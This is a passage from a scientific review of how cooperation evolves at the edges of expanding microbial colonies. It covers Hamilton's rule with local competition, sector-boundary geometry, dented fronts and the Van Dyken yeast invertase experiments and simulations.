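- The deme gains b offspring, which counts as +rb.
- Of the b − c extra offspring, a fraction q stay home and displace the same number of competitors. A fraction q of those displaced were born in the deme and have relatedness r, which counts as −q²(b − c)r.

Cooperation spreads if the sum is positive, or

b/c > (1 − q²r)/(r − q²r).

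But r depends on q as well. Two offspring born in a deme have the same parent with probability 1/N. If they do not, their parents were both born there with probability q², and in that case have relatedness r. So

r = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)q²r,

which rearranges to 1 − q²r = N(r − q²r). The right-hand side of the condition is therefore just N, and cooperation spreads only if b/N > c. Staying at home raises relatedness and local competition together, and q drops out.

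The cooperator's own share of the benefit must therefore exceed the cost of cooperating, as it would under random mixing. An individual whose share does exceed the cost does better by cooperating even without clustering, so there is no dilemma for clustering to solve. With N = 10 and q = 0.9, for example, r is about 0.37. If b = 5c, then rb − c is 0.85c and Hamilton's rule seems easily satisfied. But competition among relatives subtracts 1.20c, which brings the total to −0.35c.

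Taylor showed in *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment* (1992) that the result also holds for single individuals on a lattice, where helping neighbours brings the helper no advantage, however closely related they are. In *Altruism in viscous populations revisited* (2011), Whitlock and Van Dyken find that the cancellation is exact only when the effective size of a deme, which sets relatedness, equals the number of individuals in it. When the effective size is smaller, as it usually is in nature, limited dispersal helps cooperators. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists other conditions that prevent the cancellation, such as groups dispersing together or expanding into empty sites.

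### Empty ground as an escape

Taylor identified room to expand as the one thing that could relieve local competition in his lattice model. Hamilton had already called this "elastic expansion" in 1971. An extra offspring that settles on empty ground displaces nobody, so it does not harm its relatives.

The effect is easy to add to the sum above. Let e be the fraction of extra home-staying offspring that find an empty place. The competition term shrinks to −(1 − e)q²(b − c)r. When e is 0 the old result returns, and when e is 1 the term disappears and cooperation spreads if rb > c. Holding r at 0.37, the benefit must exceed 10 times the cost with no empty places, 3.9 times when half the extra offspring find one, and 2.7 times when all do. (Expansion would alter r as well, so these figures are only a guide.)

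*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) describes the same problem in terms of Hamilton's rule, which remains correct if relatedness is measured against the individuals one competes with, not against the whole population. A cooperator in a full habitat helps and competes with the same neighbours, so this relatedness is close to zero. At a frontier, a cooperator sector shares its benefits internally but competes for new ground with the defector sectors on either side.

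Empty places alone are not enough, however. Alizon and Taylor (2008), in *Empty sites can promote altruistic behavior*, point out that if places fill at a fixed rate, one parent's extra offspring still reduce everyone else's chances. They recover rb > c, apart from a small correction for crowding, only by letting more fertile demes fill their empty places faster. An advancing front plausibly meets this condition, since it moves faster when the growth rate is higher. With ten places per deme, selection in their model favoured costly help most easily when six were occupied, and less easily when more were empty.

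Cooperators also use up the space that protects them. Lion and Gandon expect helpers to have fewer empty sites around them than selfish individuals do, because the neighbours they help reproduce more. They count this crowding as a second cost of helping, on top of c. In very sparse neighbourhoods, though, there may be nobody nearby to help.

I think the reply works at the growing edge but not much further back, where Taylor's objection applies again because the habitat is full. Taylor also noted that no single place can stay elastic forever, so cooperators must keep finding new room. A moving frontier provides that room only until the expansion stops. Van Dyken and colleagues suggest that repeated cycles of expansion and contraction might be needed to keep selection favoring cooperators.

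Room to grow does not by itself increase the cooperators' share of the frontier either. Van Dyken and colleagues tested this in simulations that started with 10% cooperators. When the population advanced along a single line of demes, cooperators never averaged more than 10% of the frontier, and their share fell as the cost of cooperating rose. Their share was substantially higher on a front 25 demes wide. Both populations had empty ground ahead, but neighbouring demes competed to occupy it only on the wide front.

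### Growing cell groups in simulation

*Emergence of Spatial Structure in Cell Groups and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nadell, Foster and Xavier, 2010) combines separation, a benefit that diffuses, and competition for space in one computer model. It simulated every cell as a disc that takes up nutrients, grows, divides and pushes its neighbours aside. Cells could not move by themselves. In most runs they grew upwards from a flat surface, with nutrients diffusing down to them from above.

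Nadell and colleagues began with two neutral lineages and varied the nutrient supply. When nutrients were plentiful, the whole group grew and the lineages stayed mixed behind a smooth front. At moderate levels, the front remained smooth but the lineages separated into sectors. When nutrients were scarce, small bumps in the front grew into separate towers, each apparently descended from one cell.

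The common cause was the depth of the growing layer, which they summarised in a single number,

δ = √(D_G·Y·G/(μρh²)).

G is the nutrient concentration, D_G the nutrient's diffusion constant, Y the biomass produced per unit of nutrient, μ the maximum growth rate, ρ the biomass density, and h the thickness of the liquid layer through which nutrients must diffuse. A small δ means a thin growing layer. The team varied μ, G and D_G separately, and each time separation increased as δ fell.

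Nadell and colleagues measured separation as the share of growing cells within ten cell lengths of a given cell that belonged to its lineage. This index is close to r but not identical, because for a randomly mixed lineage it roughly equals that lineage's share of the population, whereas r would be 0. They treat the index as relatedness, assuming that each group's founders come at random from a large pool.

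The next simulations added cooperators that secreted an enzyme. Above a threshold concentration, the enzyme sped up the growth of every cell nearby. Making it slowed a producer's own growth in proportion to the amount made. The values for both effects came from data on elastase, an enzyme of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. There were 40 runs for each production rate, each starting with equal numbers of producers and non-producers and ending when the group was 100 µm tall.

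| Depth of growing layer | Structure | Result for enzyme producers |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 10 | Mixed | Always lost |
| δ = 2 | Sectors | Won over a narrow range of production rates |
| δ = 1 | Towers | Won over a wide range of production rates |

Results varied most from run to run when towers formed, especially when the enzyme had little effect on growth, because there were few towers and which cells founded them was random. A much smaller benefit narrowed the range in which producers won but did not eliminate it.

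These runs support the claim that separation raises payoffs, even with local competition included. They are less conclusive about the Prisoner's Dilemma because the contests within a group all began with equal numbers of each type, and so do not establish that producers lose at every frequency when mixed. When Nadell and colleagues considered many groups together, each type could invade when rare if the growing layer was thick, much as both types persist at intermediate r in the worked example. If the layer was thin, producers could usually invade and then keep non-producers out.

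Taylor's objection applied again with the smaller benefit and the highest production rate. Under these conditions, producers could invade a population of mixed groups but not one of segregated groups. Nadell and colleagues attribute this to thin growing layers, which strengthen competition within groups.

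## Which sector wins where two meet

Once drift has sorted the frontier into single-type sectors, a cooperator sector that advances faster than its neighbours can spread sideways in front of them and block their path. But defectors can still exploit the cooperators along the boundary. Whether cooperators gain more of the frontier depends on which effect moves the boundary more.

### How fast each sector advances

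Van Dyken and colleagues write the growth rates in a deme with a share f of cooperators as

W_C = W₀(1 + bf − c) and W_D = W₀(1 + bf).

Here W₀ is the growth rate without any cooperation, and b and c are fractions of W₀. Cooperators on their own (f = 1) grow at W₀(1 + b − c), and defectors on their own (f = 0) grow at W₀. Putting these rates into the formula for the speed of a front, 2√(DW), gives

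v_C = 2√(DW₀(1 + b − c)) for cooperators, and

v_D = 2√(DW₀) for defectors.

Cooperators therefore advance faster whenever b > c. With the four general payoffs, cooperators advance at 2√(DR) and defectors at 2√(DP), so cooperators are faster when R > P, which is part of the definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma. This result assumes that both types scatter equally and that 2√(DW) is the right formula for both.

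Van Dyken and colleagues used b = 0.5 and c = 0.1 in their lattice simulations. With these values, cooperators on their own grow 40% faster than defectors on their own and advance 18% faster. If cells move only because growth pushes them, as in a dense colony, cooperators advance 40% faster rather than 18%.

A separate lattice model, in *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation*, agrees with the formula on both parameters. On a long, narrow strip, cooperators moved into empty space faster when they produced more of a public good (a product that benefits both the producer and its neighbours) and more slowly when production cost more.

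The speed formula 2√(DW) may not hold for cooperators, because they may grow poorly when sparse. In the growth rates above, the benefit depends on the share of cooperators in a deme but not on their number. If a secreted enzyme were too dilute at the tip of the front to help anyone, cooperators there would lose c without gaining any benefit and grow at W₀(1 − c), slower than defectors. Growth in the denser population behind the tip might still push cooperators forward faster than defectors, but b > c would no longer guarantee it. This is an inference from the formula, and growing the two types in separate colonies would show whether it matters for a given organism.

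### How a lead becomes a wider sector

In *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*, Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012) use a geometric argument to calculate how quickly a faster sector spreads sideways. They assume that each type advances at a constant speed and that neither can enter ground the other already occupies.

Suppose that a very narrow cooperator sector starts at one point on a straight front of defectors. After a time t, the defectors have advanced a distance v_D·t. The point where the two types meet at the colony's edge is level with the defectors' front, so it is also v_D·t ahead of the starting line. Cooperators reached that point in the same time by growing along the slanting boundary, a distance of v_C·t. The two distances are one side and the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle, and the remaining side is the distance that the boundary has moved sideways. Its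 sideways speed is therefore

√(v_C² − v_D²).

Korolev and colleagues call this the equal-time argument. The sector has two boundaries, so it widens at twice the speed of each boundary, and its outer edge bulges into a circular arc.

Even a small lead in speed greatly affects the width of the sector. If cooperators advance 1% faster than defectors, each boundary moves sideways at 14% of the defectors' speed. With the 18% lead in the example above, it moves sideways at 63% of that speed. In the donation form of the game, the sideways speed simplifies to 2√(DW₀(b − c)).

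On a round colony, the boundaries curve. While the defectors' front moves outwards by a small distance dr, the boundary also turns through a small angle dφ, and the cooperators beside it cover a distance of √(dr² + r²dφ²). Setting the two travel times equal gives

dr/v_D = √(dr² + r²dφ²)/v_C,

and the solution is a logarithmic spiral,

φ = √(v_C²/v_D² − 1) × ln(r/r₀),

where φ is the angle through which the boundary has turned since the colony had radius r₀. The boundary still moves along the frontier at a constant speed, but it gains angle more and more slowly as the colony grows.

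A single cooperator sector with an 18% lead would enclose the defectors only after the colony's radius had grown about 144-fold, far more than a Petri dish allows. Ten narrow, evenly spaced cooperator sectors would close the gaps between them after the radius had grown 1.6-fold. The number of cooperator sectors that survive early drift can therefore greatly affect the outcome on a round colony.

Korolev and colleagues tested the predicted boundary shapes with two strains of baker's yeast, one of which grew faster because it lacked a mating system that slows growth. Sector boundaries were straight on straight fronts and spiral on round colonies, and where two separate colonies collided, the boundary was an arc of a circle. The team estimated the faster strain's advantage at 23% from the spirals and 17% from the collisions, compared with 18% when the strains competed in liquid. The spiral estimate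 may be too high because the faster strain could have grown over the top of the slower one. The predicted shapes also held for other pairs of strains, whose growth rates the team varied with a drug.

This is good evidence for the equal-time argument, but only for strains whose faster expansion came with an advantage in liquid culture. Cooperators expand faster than defectors but lose wherever the two mix, so the assumption that neither can enter the other's territory is much more questionable here.

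### A slower mutant that took over

The two types mix in a narrow zone along each boundary. A defector just inside a cooperator sector receives help from nearly all its neighbours and gives none, so it outgrows them by W₀c. Its descendants can spread along the frontier from deme to deme. Van Dyken and colleagues give the speed of such a wave as 2√(DW₀c), although they mainly discuss defectors that spread forwards from behind the front.

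This speed depends on the cost of cooperating but not on the benefit. The simulations in *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation* again match this result. Selfish individuals invaded faster when cooperation cost more, but the amount of public good that cooperators produced made no difference.

A local advantage like this would hardly matter if defectors had it only in crowded conditions. In the model of Korolev and colleagues, a strain that gains only when crowded cannot hold back a faster strain, because cells at the tip of the front are too sparse to interact. The faster strain settles the new ground, and the slower one can later win back only the thin strip where the two overlap. But in the model of Van Dyken and colleagues, cooperators bear the cost c at every density, including at the tip.

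Lee, Gore and Korolev (2021), in *Slow expanders invade by forming dented fronts in microbial colonies*, showed that a slower type can take over a real frontier. Colonies of *Raoultella planticola*, a soil bacterium that could not swim, developed V-shaped dents in their edges, and cells from the dents were mutants. Grown separately, the wild type (the original strain) expanded about 50% faster than the mutant.

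The team then mixed 99 parts wild type with one part mutant and placed drops of the mixture on agar. Within 48 hours, the mutant had formed a complete ring around the wild type, which stopped expanding. This might have been an effect of the first hours of growth, before the strains separated. So Lee and colleagues diluted the drops a hundredfold, which left fewer founding cells at the edge and produced distinct sectors. The wild type could now expand at full speed in its own sectors, but the mutant sectors still widened as the wild-type sectors narrowed. The result did not depend on which strain carried which fluorescent label, and it held across a range of starting mixtures.

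Lee and colleagues did not identify what gave the mutant its advantage. The review *Mechanisms driving spatial distribution of residents in colony biofilms* reports that the mutant expanded faster where it touched the wild type. A defector feeding on its neighbours would do the same, but so would a strain that exploited or harmed a competitor in some other way. The experiment shows that a lead in speed is not enough to hold a frontier, but leaves open whether the same happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

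The review also cites opposite cases, in which fast-expanding strains encircled competitors early and blocked their growth, even though some of those competitors may have been stronger locally.

### Local and global fitness

Lee and colleagues explain the dents by separating two kinds of fitness. *Global fitness* is how fast a type expands on its own, and *local fitness* is how well it competes where it meets the other type. These correspond closely to the absolute and relative fitness of cooperators and defectors. Lee and colleagues measure both as speeds. The wild type expands at speed v_w, the mutant expands at v_m, and the mutant takes over frontier from the wild type at speed u. The mutant's global advantage is v_m/v_w − 1, and its local advantage is u/v_w.

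In the equal-time argument, the sideways speed u follows from v_m and v_w. Lee and colleagues treat u as a separate quantity because it also depends on what happens where the types mix. A mutant that is gaining frontier can then form a sector with one of three shapes.

| Shape of the mutant sector | Relation between the speeds | Description |
|---|---|---|
| V-shaped dent | v_m < v_w | The mutant expands more slowly but wins at the boundary |
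| Composite bulge | v_w < v_m < √(v_w² + u²) | The mutant expands faster, and its local advantage widens the sector further |
| Circular bulge | v_m = √(v_w² + u²) | The sector widens exactly as the equal-time argument predicts |

When a faster mutant is gaining ground, it spreads sideways at a speed of at least √(v_m² − v_w²), where v_m and v_w are the expansion speeds of the mutant and the wild type, because its lead at the front is enough to move the boundary that fast. The yeast sectors that Korolev and colleagues studied were circular bulges. Lee and colleagues did not know of any observations of a composite bulge.

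They tested the theory by predicting the angle of the dents. They got the ratio of v_m to v_w from the strains grown separately, and u from the angle between the two boundaries of a mutant sector. These values determine the angle at the bottom of the dent. The theory predicted that half of this angle would average 70.4°, where 90° would mean a flat edge. The measured average over both sides of five sectors was 73.9°, which is close given that individual measurements varied by about 4°.

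The theory takes u from measurement, so it does not predict which type will win. To calculate u, Lee and colleagues needed a model of how the strains interact. In one model they simulated, the growth rates of cooperators and cheaters depend on the local mixture. In one run, the payoffs work out to R = 1, S = 0.6, T = 1.04 and P = 0.64, in units of the growth rate of pure cooperators. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the benefit of cooperation (0.4) is ten times its cost (0.04).

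In Lee and colleagues' model, cheaters formed dents in the frontier and took it over whenever they expanded more slowly than cooperators but gained a large enough advantage by cheating. The paper does not describe the model as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but its conditions for a dent match the ranking T > R > P > S exactly. This implies that defectors win at the boundary in every Prisoner's Dilemma that the model can represent, however much faster cooperators expand on their own.

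### Why a speed deficit may not stop an invader

The reason has to do with the invaders furthest ahead of the boundary. Swartz, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Competition on the edge of an expanding population*, and Eraso and Kardar study two linked equations, one for the shape of the front and one for its composition. Let h be how far the front has advanced at position x along it, and let p be the invader's share of the population there. Then

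∂h/∂t = v₀ + (v₀/2)(∂h/∂x)² + D_h ∂²h/∂x² + Δp, and

∂p/∂t = s(p)p(1 − p) + D ∂²p/∂x² + v₀(∂h/∂x)(∂p/∂x).

In the first equation, v₀ is the speed of the resident (the type already there), and Δ is the invader's speed minus the resident's. The second term arises because a tilted front grows at right angles to itself, and the third accounts for the smoothing of bumps. In the second equation, s(p) is the invader's local advantage, and the D term describes how individuals spread along the frontier. The last term describes how boundaries move away from bulges and towards dips, as they do on the rough fronts of neutral colonies.

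Suppose first that the invader has the same local advantage s₀ whatever its share. Swartz and colleagues found that a slower invader then takes over the frontier at a speed of 2√(Ds₀), however much slower it is. The few invaders furthest ahead of the boundary determine this speed, so physicists call such an invasion *pulled*. These invaders are so rare that the front around them is still almost flat, so its shape has no effect on them. As they multiply, that part of the front slows down and a dent opens, but by then other invaders have moved further along the frontier.

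Once the invader's speed advantage Δ exceeds 2Ds₀/v₀, its bulge spreads sideways faster than 2√(Ds₀), and the sector widens at about the speed the equal-time argument gives.

Suppose the invader has a local advantage only when its share exceeds some minimum p₀, so that s(p) = s₀(p − p₀). Invaders far ahead of the boundary are too rare to grow, so the invasion is *pushed*, meaning that it advances only because of the part of the boundary zone where invaders are common. If the resident expands faster, the front slopes down towards the invaders within this zone, which carries the boundary back towards them. A large enough speed disadvantage for the invader stops the invasion, and a larger one lets the resident take over frontier from the invader.

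Swartz and colleagues simulated a case with p₀ = 0.1. In their simplest approximation, expanding about 7% more slowly than the resident would be enough to stop the invader, though they found this approximation only roughly right.

Both papers assume that only a thin edge of the colony grows. *New sector morphologies emerge from anisotropic colony growth* (Swartz, Lee and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, also assumes that nutrients are abundant and that competition depends only on the local mixture. It extends the equations to colonies that grow faster in some directions than in others. A slight difference between directions changed the results only in degree, but a large one produced a kink in the losing type's front, ahead of the boundary.

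### Where the Prisoner's Dilemma fits

None of these papers says which kind of invasion a Prisoner's Dilemma produces, but the payoffs suggest that it is pulled in both the donation form and the worked example (R = 0.3, S = 0, T = 0.5, P = 0.1). A lone defector among cooperators outgrows them by T − R, which is positive in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so defectors need no minimum share to invade. Their advantage is constant in the donation form and largest when they are rare in the worked example. Under the condition that Swartz and colleagues give, the invasion would be pushed only if the defectors' advantage when common, P − S, were more than three times T − R, and even then defectors would need no minimum share.

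The equations therefore predict that defectors will invade every cooperator sector, leaving dents in the expanding front. But in the yeast experiments of Van Dyken and colleagues, cooperator sectors widened. Either something missing from the equations helped the cooperators, or the experiments began from different conditions.

One possibility is that the cooperators were already ahead. The pulled invasions above begin on a flat front, whereas a cooperator sector that has had time to bulge forward slopes down towards its boundaries. Eraso and Kardar calculated what happens to an invader that starts at the bottom of a V-shaped valley in the front. It spreads sideways at

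2√(Ds₀) − v₀g,

where g is the slope of the valley's sides. If the sides are steep enough, this speed is negative, and the residents on the higher ground close over the invader even though it has an advantage when rare.

By analogy, defectors at the foot of a cooperator bulge would have to spread uphill faster than the bulge spreads outwards. In the donation form, defectors spread at 2√(DW₀c) and the bulge at 2√(DW₀(b − c)), so defectors are faster only if c exceeds b − c. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, b − c is 0.4, so cooperators spread sideways twice as fast as defectors. With the general payoffs, defectors are faster only if T − R exceeds R − P. In the worked example both differences are 0.2, so neither type has an advantage.

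Cooperators deep inside their sector grow at rate R, while defectors at a sharp boundary grow at the average of T and P. The cooperators grow faster only if R − P exceeds T − R, which in the donation form means that b must be more than twice c.

This comparison of speeds is not a derived criterion for which type wins. Eraso and Kardar's invader has a fixed growth rate and is faster than the resident, whereas defectors are slower than cooperators and their growth depends on their neighbours. In Lee and colleagues' run with a benefit of 0.4 and a cost of 0.04, the comparison favours the cooperators by 0.36 to 0.04, but the defectors still won. A large lead in speed may therefore protect a sector that has already bulged forward but fail to protect a flat stretch of cooperators from defectors that arrive later. Nobody has shown that this happened in the yeast.

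Another possibility is that there were too few defectors ahead of the boundary. A pulled invasion depends on its most advanced members. In the equations, even a hundredth of a defector can grow and spread, but real defectors are whole individuals, and drift eliminates many of those that stray into a cooperator sector before they can multiply. Bauermann and Nelson found a related effect in simulated colonies spreading into empty space, where colonies with fewer individuals per deme advanced more slowly than the equations predict.

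If the same applies along the frontier, defectors would invade more slowly than 2√(DW₀c). The need for at least one whole defector in a deme might even act like a minimum share, and a speed deficit could then stop the invasion. But the *Raoultella* mutant also had to spread as whole cells, and it won despite a large speed deficit, so small numbers do not always protect the faster type.

The narrowness of the boundary may also have helped. Yeast cells cannot swim, so few defectors get far into a cooperator sector. Defectors could still exploit cooperators, because the sugar that cooperators release can diffuse across the boundary. The theories of dented fronts leave out this diffusion. It could feed defectors that have no cooperators beside them, but it would also spread the benefit more thinly, so it could favor either side at the boundary.

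## The yeast experiment

Contrary to these predictions, cooperators widened their sectors in an experiment with baker's yeast. Van Dyken and colleagues engineered two strains, a cooperator and a defector. The cooperator lost ground to the defector in mixed culture but grew faster on its own. The researchers then let mixtures of the two strains spread across agar.

### From a snowdrift game to a Prisoner's Dilemma

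Yeast splits sucrose into glucose and fructose using invertase, an enzyme in its cell wall. Koschwanez, Foster and Murray (2011), in *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast*, tested how much cells relied on each other's sugar by placing known numbers of them in small wells. With 8 mM sucrose, even wells that started with 512 cells showed no visible growth. With 16 mM, very few wells that started with a single cell showed growth, but every well that started with 512 cells did. When the team supplied glucose and fructose directly, at half the amount that 8 mM sucrose could have yielded, every cell founded a small colony.

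Van Dyken and colleagues used the same laboratory lineage of yeast. Their cooperators had a working invertase gene and a red fluorescent protein. Their defectors lacked the invertase gene and carried a yellow fluorescent protein, which appears green in the published images. The team also disabled genes in both strains so that neither could import sucrose whole.

In a minimal medium with sucrose as the only food, these strains would play a snowdrift game, because a rare cooperator keeps enough of the sugar it produces to raise S above P. The team made two changes to bring S below P.

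First, they added yeast extract and peptone to the sucrose. Defectors could now grow without cooperators, though more slowly than cooperators did, and the little sugar that a lone cooperator keeps no longer gave it an advantage. Van Dyken and colleagues think the defectors were probably living on amino acids, but there may be another source of food. In *Optogenetic spatial patterning of cooperation in yeast populations*, Le Bec, Pouzet and colleagues (2024) found that yeast without invertase still grew at about 30% of the normal rate on sucrose, which they attribute to sucrose splitting by itself in acidic medium. For the game, it only matters that defectors can settle new ground alone.

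Second, they added cycloheximide, a drug that slows growth by interfering with protein production. The defectors carried a resistance mutation and the cooperators did not, so a higher dose put cooperators at a greater disadvantage. The drug lowers the payoffs R and S and leaves T and P roughly unchanged. The dose has to be high enough to push S below P, but not so high that R also falls below P, because pure cooperators would then have no advantage left.

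The drug is a reliable way to set a strain's fitness disadvantage. Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012) used it on closely related yeast strains and found that the sensitive strain's disadvantage increased linearly with the dose (supplementary information for *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*). They found that measurements in liquid and on agar agreed on average. They also found no difference in fitness between red and yellow strains, so the colours are unlikely to have affected the result.

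### Liquid cultures and colonies

To check that the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, Van Dyken and colleagues first grew mixtures in shaken liquid, where all the cells share the same sugar. Every 24 hours they moved 1 µl of each culture into 128 µl of fresh medium, allowing about seven doublings a day. They measured the cooperators' share at the start and on days 1, 2 and 6, with three replicates per condition. Cooperators declined from every starting share at all four doses, from 50 to 150 nM. If there was any stable mixture of the two types, it contained less than 1% cooperators. Yet on agar, colonies of pure cooperators grew faster than colonies of pure defectors.

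The separate colonies also address the concern that cooperators might grow too poorly at a sparse front to benefit from one another, because the cooperators' colonies expanded faster overall, whatever happened at the very edge.

For the expansions, the team placed 1 µl drops of mixed cells on agar made with the same medium. Each drop held about 200,000 cells, and the cooperators' starting share was 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 99%. At the lowest share, a drop therefore contained about 2,000 cooperators, only some of them near the edge. The colonies grew for seven days. The team followed the cooperators' share in two ways:

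- They washed whole colonies off the agar at different times and counted the cells of each colour. This destroyed the colony, so each time point came from a different set of three.
- They photographed colonies after seven days and measured the share of red along circles at increasing distances from the centre, which separates the frontier from the older interior.

At 50 nM of the drug, the cooperators' share of the whole colony at first fell about as fast as it did in liquid, and then it rose. The images show the same sequence in space, with cooperators scarce near the original drop and more common further out, where their red sectors widened and the defectors' green ones narrowed. Defectors proliferated in the interior. Cooperators that started at 10% or 1% increased over a range of doses.

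Cooperators at first declined at about the same rate on agar as in shaken liquid, until the colony had had time to separate into sectors. This early fall is evidence against the objection that agar might favour cooperators from the outset because sugar is easier to steal in a shaken culture.

A second set of colonies grew on glucose instead of sucrose. Cells on glucose do not need invertase, so cooperation brings no benefit, but the drug still slows the cooperators.

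| Setting | Drug doses | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaken liquid with sucrose | 50, 75, 100 and 150 nM | Fell from every starting share |
| Colonies on sucrose | 0 to 200 nM, in steps of 25 | Low near the centre, then rose outwards |
| Colonies on glucose | 0, 75, 100 and 150 nM | Fell whenever the drug was present |

In the published measurements, the glucose colonies started with 90% cooperators, so the cooperators' share had plenty of room to fall. Its decline rules out the possibility that the cooperator strain does well at the edge of a colony for some unrelated reason. It also shows that drift alone did not raise the cooperators' share.

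Cooperators on glucose gained slightly without the drug, which suggests that the resistance mutation itself slows defectors a little. Defectors may therefore have had little or no advantage in the drug-free colonies on sucrose. The liquid tests started at 50 nM, so a rise in cooperators at 0 or 25 nM is weaker evidence about the Prisoner's Dilemma than a rise at the higher doses.

### Narrow and wide fronts

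The colonies show that cooperators became more common, but not why. To investigate the cause, Van Dyken and colleagues simulated a square lattice of demes, each holding up to K = 50 individuals. In every generation, cooperators shared a benefit equally with everyone in their deme, individuals reproduced and died, and each offspring then moved to a neighbouring deme with probability m = 0.2.

With the baseline growth rate set to 1, a deme of N individuals and a share f of cooperators grows in one generation by

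ΔN = (1 + (b − c)f) × N(1 − N/K),

while the cooperators' share changes by

Δf = −c × f(1 − f).

With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a deme of ten cooperators and ten defectors grows to about 34 individuals, 16 cooperators and 18 defectors. Twenty cooperators on their own would grow to about 37, and twenty defectors to 32. The simulation introduced chance when it converted fractions into whole individuals and when it drew the migrants.

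The second formula lacks the factor (1 − N/K), so defectors keep gaining in demes that are already full. Cooperators in the simulated interior therefore keep declining after the front has passed. With these values of b and c, the cooperators' overall share fell and then rose when simulated populations spread outwards from a central block of demes, as it did in the yeast, but only fell in populations that could not expand.

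These populations must have demixed at the front despite selection. The ratio cmN²/8, which compares selection with demixing along a line of demes, is about 6 for full demes of 50, high enough for defectors to win before sectors form. With ten individuals per deme, it is only 0.25. The tip of an advancing front has far fewer than 50 founders, which is probably why cooperators survived there, though the ratio is too rough to confirm this.

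The main test compared a population advancing along a strip one deme wide with another advancing along a strip 25 demes wide. Both strips were 150 demes long. The sides of the wide strip were joined, as on a cylinder, so every deme had neighbours on both sides. Both populations started as ten full, well-mixed rows with 10% cooperators. After 200 generations, the team measured the cooperators' share in the outermost ten rows and averaged it over 100 to 500 runs.

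If cooperating had no effect on fitness, the average would stay at 10%. Cooperators exceeded 10% only on the wide strip.

The difference comes from contact between neighbouring demes, which the wide front adds. A deme full of cooperators sends out more migrants than the deme of defectors beside it, so it fills more of the empty ground ahead of both. Migration between neighbours also lets defectors into cooperator demes, but in these runs the cooperators' gains were larger. The wide front also has more places where cooperators might take over by chance, but this cannot explain the difference, because 25 separate narrow strips would have just as many and their average would still be 10% at most.

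In another set of runs, with b = 0, cooperators bore the cost of cooperating but nobody benefited. Selection removed them more efficiently from the wide front than from the narrow one, so width does not favour costly behaviour as such. Competition between neighbouring demes favours whichever type makes its deme grow faster, which Van Dyken and colleagues call "survival of the fastest".

Cooperators can still succeed on a narrow strip if they happen to take over its tip. Defectors behind them then have to catch up by spreading through demes that are already occupied. From the speed formulas for the two waves, cooperators stay ahead as long as 1 + b − c is greater than c, or

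(1 + b)/2 > c.

With b = 0.5, any cost below 0.75 would satisfy the condition, which can hold even when b is negative. A trait that costs its bearer 0.3 and harms its neighbours by 0.2 would also stay ahead, because 0.3 is less than (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. Being alone at the tip therefore protects almost any type, helpful or harmful. On a wide front, sectors with the harmful trait would advance more slowly than their neighbours and lose ground, although the team inferred this from the formulas and left a full study for later.

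The yeast experiment had no narrow counterpart. The evidence that competition between neighbours is necessary therefore comes from the simulation, and the widening sectors in the colonies are consistent with it. (The other yeast study of 2013 did use a one-dimensional habitat, but with defectors that depended on cooperators for food.)

### Open questions

The drug supplied nearly all of the cost of cooperating. Koschwanez and colleagues measured the cost of making invertase at only 0.35% in yeast that they forced to produce it. A cooperator that lost its invertase gene by mutation would avoid roughly that cost but would still be sensitive to the drug. The experiment's defectors therefore had a far larger advantage over cooperators than natural mutants usually would. This helps in testing the game, because cooperators won despite the larger disadvantage.

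Van Dyken and colleagues conclude that colony growth inhibits invasion by defector mutants. Some of their colonies started with only 1% defectors, but those defectors were in the drop from the beginning, before sectors formed. The experiment did not include a mutant that arises later, at the front of an established cooperator sector, the case in which the theory of dented fronts predicts an invasion.

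The assumption that the most cooperative sectors are the fastest is also open to doubt. The team compared pure cooperators with pure defectors, but not with mixtures of the two. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, report that yeast on sucrose can do best as a group when some cells make no invertase. If the same held at the frontier in the richer medium, "survival of the fastest" would favour mixed stretches over pure cooperators, at least until drift or selection changed the mixture.

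The simulation also keeps every benefit inside the deme that produced it, whereas the sugar that yeast cooperators produce diffuses to other cells. Le Bec and colleagues measured the effect of this diffusion with yeast that makes invertase only under blue light. They fixed the cells in a gel, projected stripes of light onto them, and compared the growth of cooperators in the lit stripes with that of cells in the dark ones. The lit stripes always covered a quarter of the area. Cooperators had the largest advantage when their stripes were roughly 1.25 to 5 mm wide. In narrower stripes, too much sugar reached the dark cells, and in wider ones, the cooperators in the middle ran short of sucrose.

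Young sectors in a colony are probably narrower than 1.25 mm, because the yeast fronts that Korolev and colleagues studied had advanced only about 3 mm after five days. But cells are packed more densely in a colony than in the gel, so they take up sugar before it travels as far. Le Bec and colleagues put the typical distance in colonies at a few hundred micrometres. Even so, a young sector would lose sugar across much of its width, which the simulation ignores.

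The gel experiment also suggests that cooperators gain something in return from neighbouring cells without invertase. Those cells leave the sucrose around them untouched, and it diffuses to the nearest cooperators. Cooperators grew best along the borders of wide stripes. Something similar may have helped them hold their boundaries in the colonies, but nobody has tested this in an expanding front.

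The experiment tested only one public good, invertase, and yeast is unusually favourable to the formation of sectors because its cells cannot move by themselves. Van Dyken and colleagues accept that their result would not apply to species whose offspring disperse very long distances, because sectors would never form. They expect it to apply where dispersal is local and the population advances quickly compared with the movement of individuals across sector boundaries, so they extend it to pathogens, invasive species and humans. Foster told Quanta Magazine that the mechanism was probably fundamental for microbes, but he was not yet convinced that it promotes cooperation in other organisms. He pointed out that colonies of social insects do not segregate genetically as they grow.

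*Microbial expansion-collision dynamics promote cooperation and coexistence on surfaces* (Xu and Van Dyken, 2017) later extended the result within yeast. Colonies spread until they collided, over repeated rounds of settlement. Cooperators either dominated or coexisted with defectors, depending on the cost of cooperating and the distance between founding cells. Without the cycle of expansion and collision, defectors took over.

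The colonies and the simulation do not yield a general rule for when cooperators win, one that covers both how their sectors form and the competition that follows. Van Dyken and colleagues leave that rule to a fuller theory of how the advance of a wide front interacts with the spread of defectors within it.

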